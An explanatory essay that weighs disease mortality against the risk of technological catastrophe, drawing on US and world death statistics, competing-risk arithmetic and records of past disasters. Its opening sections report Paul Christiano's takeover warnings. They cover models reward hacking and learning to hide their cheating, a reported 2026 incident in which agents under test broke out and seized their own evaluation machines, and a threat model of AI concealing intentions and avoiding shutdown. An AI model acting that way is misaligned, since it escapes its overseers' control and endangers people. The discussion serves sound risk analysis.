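# Does advancing technology shift the main risk of death from disease to catastrophic accidents?

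## The claim that an AI accident is the likeliest cause of death

On 9 November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that, for most of them, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident." Arguments of this kind start from two trends. Medicine, sanitation and better food have lowered the chance of dying from disease for more than a century, and over the same period people have built things that could kill far more people than any earlier accident could. If both trends continue, the argument goes, human-made disaster will eventually replace illness as the main threat to a person's life. Whether that is right depends on how fast each risk is changing and how large the risk of disaster is to begin with.

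Christiano was giving the Hinton Lectures, a yearly series that the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton co-founded. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026) gives the dates as 9 to 11 November, and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 places the remark on the Monday, the first evening. Christiano worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and he runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human interests.

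In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he also joined the company's board, but his own announcement mentions only the nonprofit's. Headlines emphasized his board position, but Rob Wiblin, who introduces the published transcript, stresses that Christiano spoke for himself and not for OpenAI.

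### What he said, and his reasons

Before the remark about the audience, Christiano made a more careful claim that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, some of it in the next six to twelve months. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the chance would be much lower, since he does not expect them to take the very fastest path, but he called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He also said that no such number comes from a quantitative model and that there is no class of similar past events to consult. In September he had put the risk at 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three, again as a personal belief.

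News coverage changed some of these details. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (2026), a Turkish report, applied the coin-flip odds to the next three years and then treated them as a risk of human extinction. Christiano gave no date and was talking about takeover. The Chinese technology site IT之家 applied the remark about the people in the room to people alive today.

His reasons concern how companies train AI models and how quickly the models are improving. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The model may come to pursue the score itself, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get it. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, some models learn to cheat less visibly.

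Christiano's main example was an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. He thinks the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take control of anything much larger. Before the lectures, he told reporters that the harm from this and similar events was very small in scale, BetaKit reported. He was concerned about what the same behaviour would do in far more powerful systems.

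Christiano thinks those systems could arrive soon because AI is starting to automate AI research, and he explains how in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Once AI can do all of the research, each improvement produces more and better automated researchers, which produce the next improvement. He thinks this loop might overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. If it does, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the nearly ten-year-old design behind today's language models. He expects people to lose control of the resulting systems permanently unless alignment, the work of making AI pursue what its makers intend, becomes much more robust first.

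There are doubts about every link in this chain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shares much of the alarm, but in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) he lists several ways a larger version of the July incident could end well. An agent might stop once it has collected its reward, or because of the risks of continuing, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. The Polish site Spider's Web, in *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), accepts that current models game their tests and exploit security holes, and then lists what else the scenario requires. Future systems would have to hide their intentions for long enough, anticipate their overseers, acquire resources and avoid disconnection. Progress would also have to continue without hitting limits of data, energy or computing.

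That division of the evidence seems fair. The July incident supports the early part of the chain, where a system cheats and gets round its controls. It is much weaker evidence that a later system could hold out against governments trying to stop it.

### From takeover to death

An AI takeover, as Christiano defines it, would not necessarily kill anyone. He means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humanity could not keep its environment habitable. In his September statement, he goes a little further and raises the possibility that most people would die. But he would consider a takeover terrible even if everybody survived, because people would have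 lost the power to govern themselves.

So the claim about the audience needs a step that the claim about takeover does not. For any one person:

chance of dying in an AI accident = (chance of a takeover × chance of dying if it happens) + chance of dying in a lesser AI accident

Christiano's rough values for the first factor were 50% for the fastest path and, in September, 4% and 15% for the overall risk of losing control. He gave no number for the second, the chance of dying in a takeover. For illustration, if a takeover has a 50% chance of happening and a person would have a one-in-three chance of dying in it, their risk is about 17%. If they would have a nine-in-ten chance of dying, it is 45%. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author whom Antena 3 cites as a sceptic, grants that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity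 disappears. His objection is to extinction in particular, and Christiano's remark could be true without it if enough people died.

"Most likely reason" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the most likely cause of death can have well under half of the total probability if no other single cause has more. So it is easier for AI to outrank heart disease and cancer individually than to outrank all disease combined. Checking whether it does either requires mortality tables, and the answer varies with age.

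The reporter Kyle Orland mentioned cancer and heart disease alongside Christiano's remark in *OpenAI board member worries an AI "takeover" of society could be months away* (2026). Christiano did not bring up disease when he made the claim. He did not argue in his opening remarks or his September statement that technology replaces deaths from illness with deaths from disasters, and Wiblin's summary of the three lectures contains no such argument.

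When Christiano spoke of "the most likely way we die", as quoted in Fortune (2023), he was describing how an AI disaster would unfold, with AI systems already in use everywhere. He was not comparing AI with other causes of death. *AGI Is Probably What Will Kill You*, an undated company essay from AE Studio, does make that comparison. It suggests that a failure to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might be more likely to kill the reader than accidents, disease or nuclear war.

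### The general argument

The wider argument about technology has four steps:

1. Technology lowers the chance of dying from natural causes.
2. Technology also adds new ways for a great many people to die at once.
3. The chance of dying in such a disaster does not shrink as fast as the chance of dying from disease.
4. So disasters become the main risk of death.

The first step combines a documented past decline in deaths from disease with a forecast, based on a long trend, that the decline will continue. The second step is also partly documented, since nuclear weapons exist and single industrial accidents have killed thousands of people. But no technological accident has ever killed a sizeable share of humanity, so the evidence for the largest events consists of possible mechanisms rather than past cases. The third step is entirely a forecast, because it compares a trend that statisticians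 can measure with one that they cannot.

Step 2 also leaves out the disasters that technology prevents. AE Studio points out that a species that stops developing remains exposed to asteroids and other threats to its existence, and that given enough time one of them will end it. The argument needs to subtract the dangers that technology removes from the new ones it creates.

Step 4 also doesn't follow from the first three steps, even if they are all true. Those steps imply that disasters make up a growing share of the risk, but a growing share can stay small. If the yearly chance of dying from disease fell from 1% to 0.5% and stayed there, while the yearly chance of dying in a disaster stayed at 0.1%, the risk from disasters would go from a tenth of the risk from disease to only a fifth. Step 4 requires either that the risk from disasters is already large or that the risk from disease keeps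 falling until it is the smaller of the two. Ageing may well stop it from falling that far.

Christiano's claim and the general argument could each be true without the other. If a takeover is as likely as he fears and would kill most people, AI could be the most likely cause of death for his audience even if disease mortality stayed where it is today. The general argument would still hold if AI turned out to be harmless but another technology, such as engineered viruses, kept the risk of disaster high.

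### Terms

*Natural causes* of death are disease and ageing, and *external causes* are accidents, violence, suicide and poisoning. This division is based on what killed the person, not where the danger came from. A death from an engineered virus therefore counts as a death from disease, even though it belongs with the disasters in the argument above.

The *yearly chance of death* is the probability that a person alive at the start of a year dies during it, from any cause or from a particular one. The chance from a single cause is often tiny, so risk analysts use the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death. A yearly chance of 0.1% is 1,000 micromorts.

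A *global catastrophe* kills a substantial share of the world's population. Writers use different thresholds for "substantial", so an estimate is hard to interpret unless it states its own. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In a talk in March 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and all of the human species' potential. The two categories only partly overlap. A permanent AI takeover could be existential even if it killed nobody, while a war that killed a quarter of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if humanity fully recovered.

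An *AI accident* is harm from an AI system doing what its developers did not intend. *Misuse* is harm that people cause with AI on purpose. Hinton was worried about misuse when he told the New York Times, in remarks that Fortune repeated, that it is hard to keep the technology from bad actors. An AI takeover counts as an accident, even though the AI systems would be acting purposefully, because nobody meant to build systems with those purposes. Christiano's remark, as he phrased it, does not cover deaths from misuse, such as a terrorist's use of AI to make a pathogen.

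### What people die of now

Heart disease, cancer and unintentional injury account for about half of all deaths in the United States. Unintentional injury is the official name for accidents and includes most drug overdoses. The US figures below are the National Center for Health Statistics' counts for 2024. The world figures are estimates by the World Health Organization and, for cancer, by its research agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer. All figures are rounded, and the rates are deaths divided by population, with no adjustment for age.

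| Cause | US deaths, 2024 | US deaths per 100,000 people | World deaths in a year | World deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 683,000 | 201 | 9.1 million (2021) | 115 |
| Cancer | 620,000 | 182 | 9.7 million (2022) | 120 |
| Unintentional injury | 197,000 | 58 | 3.2 million (recent estimate) | 40 |
| All causes | 3.07 million | 900 | 68 million (2021) | 860 |

The two heart disease figures are not quite comparable, because the world figure covers only ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, while the American category is broader. Adding stroke and other circulatory diseases would raise the world figure to roughly 20 million. The world total for deaths from all causes is unusually high because COVID-19 killed nearly nine million people in 2021.

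The average American has about a 0.9% chance of dying in a given year, which is 9,000 micromorts, or around 25 a day. Heart disease accounts for about 2,000 of the 9,000 and unintentional injury for a little under 600. The risk varies with age, from around one in a thousand per year for a twenty-year-old to above one in ten for a ninety-year-old. The ranking of causes also changes with age, and unintentional injury is already the leading cause of death for Americans between the ages of 1 and 44.

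## How fewer deaths from disease change what people die of

In 1900 the three leading causes of death in the United States were pneumonia, tuberculosis and diarrhoeal disease. Together with diphtheria they caused a third of all deaths, and 40% of the people they killed were children under five, according to *Control of infectious diseases* (1999), a review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By 1997 heart disease and cancer caused 54.7% of deaths. Children under five accounted for 30.4% of all deaths in 1900 and 1.4% in 1997.

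The epidemiologist Abdel Omran named this change in *The Epidemiologic Transition* (1971, reprinted 2005). He described an age of pestilence and famine, then an age in which pandemics receded and life expectancy rose to 40 or more, and finally an age of "degenerative and man-made diseases", with life expectancy above 70 and heart disease, cancer and stroke as the main killers.

Omran's theory describes how some diseases replace others as causes of death. In *Population health in transition*, the demographer John Caldwell sorts past deaths into infectious, degenerative and violent ones, then sets the violent ones aside because they can happen at any age. So the epidemiologic transition supports the claim that deaths from disease have moved to later ages, but it doesn't show whether accidents or disasters will become the main cause of death afterwards.

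The table gives US deaths per 100,000 people from *Death Rates by Cause of Death, 1900–2001*, a compilation of official statistics.

| Cause | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 194 | 23 | 0.3 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 202 | 31 | 24 |
| Cancer | 64 | 140 | 201 |
| Heart, artery and kidney disease | 345 | 511 | 340 |

These rates aren't adjusted for age, and cancer rose partly because there are more old people. An age-adjusted rate removes that effect by holding the population's mix of ages fixed. *Trends in Mortality Among Females in the United States, 1900–2010* (Hahn, Chang and colleagues, 2018) found that the age-adjusted cancer death rate for American women peaked in 1940 and then fell by 23%.

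The same change is still under way worldwide. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) reports the latest estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). Infections, malnutrition and complications of birth and pregnancy accounted for 30% of deaths in 2000 and 17% in 2023. The average age at death rose from 46.8 years in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023. For men in sub-Saharan Africa it was still only 35.6, partly because the population there is so young.

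Provisional figures for 2025 show that the three leading causes of death in the US were the same as in 2024 and that the age-adjusted death rate was the lowest on record (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026, *Mortality in the United States*).

### Why deaths from disease fell

Hahn and colleagues note that much of the fall in deaths from infectious disease among American women came before antibiotics and immunization. By 1950, the women's age-adjusted death rates for tuberculosis, for pneumonia and influenza, and for diarrhoeal disease had each dropped by more than 85%.

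Better sanitation probably explains much of the fall in deaths from disease. In a study of large American cities cited by Hahn and colleagues, clean water and waste disposal were associated with almost half of the fall in mortality between 1900 and 1940, and with three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality. This is only one estimate of an association, so sanitation's true contribution could be quite different. Higher incomes, more schooling and less crowded housing probably helped too, but Hahn and colleagues give no figure for these.

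Medicine became more important in reducing deaths after 1950. One estimate attributes 47% of the fall in heart disease mortality since 1980 to treatment and 44% to changes in risk factors. All such explanations are hypothetical and imprecise, because the causes interact and the records are uneven.

There is decent evidence for the argument's first step, that technology lowers deaths from disease. Sewers may have contributed as much as drugs, and income and schooling, which depend only partly on technology, may also have helped. Industrial products have also made people ill. The age-adjusted rate of heart disease among American women nearly doubled by 1950 before falling by 71%, and cigarettes are one likely reason for the rise.

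*The rise and fall of diseases*, a history of health in Europe since about 1700, disputes Omran's use of the word "degenerative" for heart disease and cancer. These diseases mostly strike in middle and old age, but the article argues that outside causes such as smoking and alcohol produce most cases. If so, deaths from them could fall much further without any progress against ageing. They have already fallen further than Omran's scheme suggested. Mortality in many rich countries began a new decline around 1970, and some researchers have added a fourth stage to the scheme, in which the same diseases kill people later in life.

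### Recent reversals

*Mortality Trends by Causes of Death and Healthcare during a Period of Global Uncertainty* describes how AIDS set back many African countries and how Eastern Europe failed to keep up with the West's progress against heart disease. Santosa, Wall and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research on Omran's theory in *The development and experience of epidemiological transition theory over four decades* and found evidence for and against it.

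In the United States, death rates rose between 2000 and 2010 among white women aged 25 to 34 and 45 to 54. Earlier research had linked similar increases largely to drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and liver disease. COVID-19 pushed the age-adjusted US death rate to a peak of about 880 per 100,000 in 2021. By 2024 the rate had fallen by about 18%, McPhillips reported in *US death rate dropped back to pre-Covid levels in 2024, CDC report says*. Life expectancy that year reached a record 79.0 years, according to the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline in 2024* (2026). Worldwide, COVID-19 was the leading cause of death in 2021 but had dropped to 20th by 2023.

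None of these reversals has yet undone the long decline in the countries with the best records, but they show that a single new disease can become the leading cause of death within two years.

### Competing risks

If doctors cure one disease, the people they save will eventually die of something else. Every other cause then accounts for a larger share of deaths, even if none has become more dangerous. For this reason, statisticians call causes of death *competing risks*.

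Suppose accidents kill 60 of every 100,000 people each year and disease kills 840, which are roughly the American rates if we ignore suicide and homicide.

accidents' share of deaths = 60 ÷ (60 + 840) = 6.7%

Now halve the disease rate at every age and leave the accident rate alone:

accidents' share of deaths = 60 ÷ (60 + 420) = 12.5%

Accidents' share of deaths has nearly doubled, although nobody is more likely to have an accident this year than before. A newspaper could truthfully report that accidents now cause one death in eight instead of one in fifteen, and many readers would conclude that life had become more dangerous.

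In the GBD figures, for example, the age-adjusted death rate from infections, malnutrition and the complications of birth and pregnancy fell by 48% between 2000 and 2023. The rate from all other causes fell by only 24%, so their share of the total rose from 74% to 80%. Similarly, accidents other than car crashes became one of the five major causes of death among American women between 1900 and 2010, although their age-adjusted rate fell by 64%. This doesn't settle whether accident rates as a whole have risen, since cars and drug overdoses have added to them.

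A cause's share of deaths and its yearly rate both differ from the *lifetime chance* of dying from it, which is usually what people want to know. If the yearly rate is the same at every age, the lifetime chance is simple to calculate:

lifetime chance = yearly rate × life expectancy

With an accident rate of 60 per 100,000 and a life expectancy of 79, the lifetime chance of dying in an accident is 4.7%. From about age 45, the US death rate in Ahmad and colleagues' figures doubles roughly every eight or nine years. Halving the death rate from disease would therefore make a 70-year-old about as safe as a 61-year-old is now, and add something like eight years to life expectancy. With a life expectancy of 87 and the same accident rate, the lifetime chance of dying in an accident rises to 5.2%.

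| Measure | Before | After halving disease rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accident deaths per 100,000 people a year | 60 | 60 |
| Accidents' share of deaths, at first | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Lifetime chance of dying in an accident | 4.7% | 5.2% |

Accidents' share of deaths therefore nearly doubles, while the lifetime chance of dying in an accident barely changes. The rise in the share is also temporary, because disease deaths increase again as more people reach their eighties and nineties, and the share moves back towards the lifetime figure. The calculation is rough because accident rates vary with age (old people die of falls, for example), but the gap between the two measures is large enough that allowing for this would not close it.

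Fewer deaths from one disease can also raise the death rate from another. Hahn and colleagues list better diagnosis, smoking and the decline of infections as possible reasons for the rise in heart disease before 1950. More people surviving infection would mean more deaths from heart disease in total, but the rate at any given age would rise only if those survivors had weaker hearts than everyone else. That may well be true, since childhood illness can do lasting damage.

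### What curing cancer would add

Demographers use a *cause-deleted life table* to measure how much a disease shortens life expectancy. They start with 100,000 imaginary newborns and the current death rates at each age, subtract the deaths due to that disease, and work out how many of the newborns would reach each birthday. The gain from eliminating the disease is the average length of these lives minus ordinary life expectancy.

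The official *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* give a newborn a 31% chance of eventually dying of heart disease and a 22% chance of dying of cancer. Eliminating heart disease would have added almost four years to life expectancy. The gain is small for such a common cause of death because most of the people saved would have been old, and something else would have killed them fairly soon.

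Curing cancer would add about three years to life expectancy. If cancer makes up 22% of the risk of death at every age, curing it cuts the death rate by 22%. Since the death rate doubles every eight or nine years of age, this gives people the death rate of those about three years younger. The same method gives between four and five years for heart disease, which is a little above the official figure because heart disease kills people later than cancer does.

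These tables assume that people saved from one disease face the same remaining risks as everybody else. That is too optimistic for a heavy smoker saved from lung cancer, because smoking also damages the heart. But a treatment that slowed ageing would lower the risk of many diseases at once, and could add far more to life expectancy than the tables suggest for curing any one of them.

### A world without ageing

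If people kept the health of a 20-year-old indefinitely, with a yearly chance of death of about 0.07%, their life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this figure in a model to weigh the lives AI could save against the risk it adds. Half of people would die within about 990 years, and the average is higher because a few would live for several thousand.

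The 0.07% figure is realistic, if slightly high. The death rate for Americans aged 15 to 24 was 0.067% in 2024 and 0.062% in 2025, and the lower rate, if it held at every age, would give a life expectancy of about 1,600 years. Accidents, suicide and homicide cause most deaths at that age, so they would also cause most deaths in a world without ageing.

Gizmodo's *If You Could Only Die in Sudden Accidents, How Long Would You Live?* reports a much longer life expectancy of 8,938 years, from a simulation in which car crashes cause most deaths. The article states that the simulation includes only a few kinds of accident. Unintentional injuries killed 58 of every 100,000 people in the US in 2024, and that rate alone would limit life expectancy to about 1,700 years.

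The simulation also assumes that no war or pandemic kills most of humanity, which would be a very large omission in a world without ageing. Suppose disasters gave everyone an extra 0.1% chance of death each year. Over an ordinary 79-year life, a person would have just under an 8% chance of dying in a disaster. Without ageing, that chance would be 59%, even with the same annual risk, because people would be exposed to it for centuries and little else would kill them first.

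People might also become more cautious if they did not age. *How Will You Die?* (Hodgeson, 2022), another AE Studio essay, argues that they should, since they would have more to lose. Hodgeson uses his own choices during the pandemic as an example. He expected 50 more good years, put his chance of catching COVID-19 at 80% and of dying from it at 0.3%, and thought isolation would remove 90% of the risk while making life 20% worse. On those numbers, about six months of isolation was worth it. With 1,000 years to lose, the same calculation would justify nearly eleven years. If people became that careful, ordinary accidents would decline, and disasters that nobody can avoid by staying at home would make up an even larger share of the remaining risk.

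### Hodgeson's nuclear example

Hodgeson's main example is nuclear war. He assumes nine nuclear-armed states, a 1% yearly chance that each of them attacks another, and a 2% chance that any given person dies as a result of an attack.

yearly chance of death = 9 × 1% × 2% = 0.18%

The chance of surviving for *y* years is then about e^(−0.0018*y*), which falls to one half after ln 2 ÷ 0.0018, or 385 years. His harsher version assumes 15 armed states, each with a 2% chance of attacking in a given year, and 4% of people killed in each attack. That raises the yearly chance of being killed to 1.2%, and the chance of surviving falls to one half after 58 years.

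He says that in a world not so different from ours, nuclear weapons would be more likely to kill us than cancer and heart disease. He is right under the harsher inputs, which give a person about a 60% chance of dying in a nuclear attack over 79 years. The milder inputs give about 13%, well below the lifetime chances for heart disease and cancer in the official tables. Without ageing, though, nuclear war would cause roughly 70% of deaths even under the milder inputs.

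Both sets of inputs look too high, given that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nine states with a 1% chance each a year would mean a nuclear attack about every 11 years, and the harsher inputs would mean one about every three.

Hodgeson admits that he assumes attacks are independent and the risk is constant. Attacks are clearly not independent, because one attack makes retaliation far more likely, so they would come in clusters. Clustering would concentrate the deaths in a few terrible years, but a person's average yearly risk would still be about 0.18% as long as the average number of deaths per year stayed the same.

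The assumption of constant risk matters much more over a period as long as 385 years. If the yearly chance started at 0.18% and fell by 1% of its value each year, a person who never aged would have only about a one-in-six chance of ever dying in a nuclear war. If it grew by 1% of its value each year instead, that person's chance of having died in one would reach 50% after about 160 years.

Uncertainty about the risk has a similar effect. If the true yearly risk were equally likely to be zero or 0.36%, the average would still be 0.18%, but the chance of dying in a nuclear war would stay below 50% however long people lived, because there would be a 50% chance of no danger at all. Hodgeson's 0.18% may be a usable estimate of next year's risk, given his inputs, but the 385-year figure depends on that risk staying the same for longer than nuclear weapons, or most of the states that own them, have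 existed.

### How much follows from arithmetic alone

If disease becomes less deadly and external dangers stay the same, external causes must account for a larger share of deaths, whatever role technology plays. But the effect is small as long as people age. At a rate of 60 accidental deaths per 100,000 people a year, a life expectancy of 100 years would mean a 6% lifetime chance of dying in an accident. Life expectancy would have to exceed 800 years for accidents to cause half of all deaths at that rate.

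Past progress against disease has come nowhere near making accidents the main cause of death. The age-adjusted death rate for American women fell by 74% between 1900 and 2010, yet unintentional injury still causes only about 6% of US deaths. Without a large change in ageing, disasters could kill most people only if each person's yearly chance of dying in one were almost 0.9% over a 79-year life. That is about the average American's current yearly risk of dying from all causes combined.

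When fewer people die of disease, car crashes, falls and overdoses grow as a share of deaths in the same proportion as nuclear war or an AI takeover. Falling disease rates therefore can't show that the main risk is shifting to *catastrophic* accidents in particular. That would require evidence that catastrophes are likely enough to be a greater risk than ordinary accidents.

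## What the record shows about deaths from technology

Driving, flying and paid work have all become much safer per mile, per flight and per worker. In the United States, car crashes killed 18.65 people per 100 million miles driven in 1923, the first year with an estimate of distance driven, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. By 2023 the rate had fallen 93%, to 1.38. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives a lower rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), partly because it counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road.

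A person's own risk hasn't fallen nearly as much, because people drive so much more:

yearly chance of dying on the road = deaths per mile × miles driven per person

In 2023, Americans drove about 9,700 miles per person, and 1.38 people died for every 100 million miles driven, which works out to 13.4 road deaths per 100,000 people. In 1913, when the country had only 1.3 million vehicles, crashes killed 4,200 people, or about 4 in every 100,000. The average American is therefore roughly three times as likely to die on the road as in 1913, though less than half as likely as in 1937, when the rate peaked. Worldwide, about 1.3 million people die on the roads each year. According to Our World in Data, this number has hardly changed for decades, while the population has grown.

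Air safety has improved even more. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the chance of dying per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). Single years vary a lot because a few crashes account for most of the deaths. In 2025 there were eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, and two of them caused 77% of the 394 deaths on board, according to the airline industry's trade body, IATA (2026).

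The US workplace death rate fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 4 in 1997, according to CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*. Some of that fall came from people moving out of mines and factories into safer jobs, but mining itself also became about 13 times safer per worker over the century. Progress has since stalled, with the Bureau of Labor Statistics reporting 3.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2013 and the same rate in 2024 (*Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Summary, 2024*, 2026).

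| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| US road deaths per 100 million miles | 18.65 (1923) | 1.38 (2023) |
| US road deaths per 100,000 people | 30.8 (1937, the peak) | 13.4 (2023) |
| World airline deaths per 100 million boardings | 286 (1968–1977) | 7.3 (2018–2022) |
| US work deaths per 100,000 workers | 37 (1933) | 4 (1997) |
| All US accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 34.0 (1992, the low) | 58.1 (2024) |

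### Why accidental deaths rose again in the United States

The death rate from all accidents, shown in the last row of the table, has risen by 71% since 1992, according to the National Safety Council's *Deaths by Cause*. Between 1900 and 1992, the age-adjusted death rate from accidents had fallen by 61%, nearly as much as the rate from all causes, which had fallen by 64%. The National Safety Council's *Where We've Been* now puts the declines since 1900 at about 39% for accidents and 71% for all causes.

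Most of the rise is due to drug overdoses, which make up the bulk of accidental poisonings. Poisoning killed 75,761 people in 2024, according to CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024*. Without those deaths, the accidental death rate that year would have been about 36 per 100,000, close to the 1992 rate, which includes poisonings. Falls killed another 43,020 people aged 65 and over.

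Overdose deaths seem to be partly technological, as deaths from cigarettes are, though this is debatable. Drug companies developed the painkillers that started the opioid epidemic in the 1990s, and chemists now make illegal fentanyl cheaply enough to replace heroin. But heroin itself dates from the nineteenth century, and most other rich countries had access to the same drugs without losing nearly as many people. The difference came from marketing, careless prescribing and smuggling. The number of deaths can also drop quickly. The National Safety Council's *Top 10 Preventable Injuries* reports that poisoning deaths fell by 24% between 2023 and 2024.

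Deaths from falls are mostly a result of medical success, because more people now live to an age at which a broken hip can kill them.

Overdoses and falls kill people one at a time, so the rise since 1992 isn't evidence that catastrophes are becoming more likely. But it counts against the idea that accident rates automatically fall as a country gets richer and its technology improves.

### Large disasters and their disputed death tolls

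In August 1975 a typhoon stalled over Henan province in central China, and the Banqiao dam collapsed along with about 60 others. Chinese officials later said that about 26,000 people drowned. With deaths from the epidemics and hunger that followed, the total is about 171,000, and some Chinese critics of large dams have put it at 230,000.

In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and a cloud of toxic gas spread over the city at night. The first official count was 2,259 deaths, and the state government later confirmed 3,787. Campaigners for the survivors estimate up to 25,000, counting people who died of their injuries over the following decades.

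Estimates of deaths from the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in what is now Ukraine, vary widely. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. A 2006 study led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis predicted about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, and Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, estimated 93,000 deaths in total.

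The larger Chernobyl figures depend on an assumption about very small doses of radiation. If risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose, then a tiny risk for each of several hundred million people adds up to thousands of deaths:

extra cancer deaths = people exposed × average dose × risk per unit of dose

With 500 million people, an average radiation dose of half a millisievert and a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the estimate is 12,500 deaths. If doses that small are harmless, nearly all of those deaths drop out of the estimate. Counting deaths can't show which estimate is right, because ordinary cancers will kill tens of millions of people in the same population.

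A research accident may have killed more people than all three of these disasters together. In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in China and the Soviet Union, about 20 years after H1N1 had vanished from the human population. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Flu viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so this one had almost certainly spent the intervening years in a freezer. It could have escaped from a laboratory or come from a trial of a live vaccine that hadn't been weakened enough. In a 2015 review, the biosecurity researchers Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall considered the vaccine trial more likely. A common estimate is that the pandemic killed 700,000 people, though those deaths are hard to separate from the normal toll of seasonal flu.

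If COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, that accident killed far more people than any of these. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. In June 2025 an expert group advising the WHO concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to a spillover from animals, but the group couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it needed. US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, and those that favour a laboratory mostly do so with low confidence.

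Whether technology has already caused a catastrophe on that scale depends heavily on the unsolved question of a laboratory origin. Someone who thinks a laboratory origin is only 20% likely should still count three million expected deaths, over four times the usual estimate for the 1977 flu. Even if a laboratory origin were certain, those 15 million deaths would average 300,000 a year over the past half-century, less than a quarter of the yearly deaths on the world's roads. Ordinary accidents have so far killed far more people than technological catastrophes, but we can't tell from that alone how likely a much larger catastrophe is.

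### Is there a trend in technological disasters?

The main international record of disasters is EM-DAT, a database run by the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) in Belgium. An industrial, transport or other technological accident usually qualifies if it kills at least ten people or affects at least 100. CRED (2022) counted 5,390 of these accidents between 2000 and 2021, with 166,068 reported deaths, or about 7,500 a year. The 1975 Banqiao dam failure in China may have killed as many people as all of these accidents combined.

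Most accidents in EM-DAT involve old, ordinary technology. According to Delforge, Below and colleagues (2022), road crashes and sinking boats in Africa killed about 40,000 people over the period, nearly a quarter of the worldwide total. Better roads and enough lifejackets would prevent many of these deaths. A trend in them is therefore weak evidence about whether advanced technology is becoming more dangerous.

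The number of technological disasters in the database rose for most of the twentieth century and has fallen since the early 2000s. Much of the rise probably reflects better reporting. CRED set up the database in 1988 and had to reconstruct earlier decades from surviving sources, which tend to miss small accidents and accidents in poor countries. Recorded earthquakes and volcanic disasters show a similar rise, although geological activity did not increase. The recent fall is more likely to be real, since reporting has presumably not got worse.

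The records miss small accidents, which add little to total deaths, but governments have also hidden some large ones. China kept the details of the Banqiao disaster secret for decades. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia admitted that the spores had come from a military laboratory.

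Natural disasters still kill more people than technological ones. Our World in Data estimates that they kill 10,000 to 20,000 people in most years, and tens or hundreds of thousands in years with a major earthquake or cyclone. CRED's *2025 disasters in numbers* records 358 natural disasters in 2025, which killed 16,607 people. In the early twentieth century, single floods and droughts in China and India each killed more than a million people. Deaths have fallen since then mostly because of better food supplies, warnings and buildings. The distinction between natural and technological disasters can be arbitrary, because a dam that bursts in a typhoon could count as either.

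Over the past century, technology has probably prevented more disaster deaths than it has caused, provided COVID-19 had a natural origin. The balance is much less clear if the virus came from a laboratory. Either way, deaths in the worst events are too irregular to show a reliable trend.

### Normal accidents

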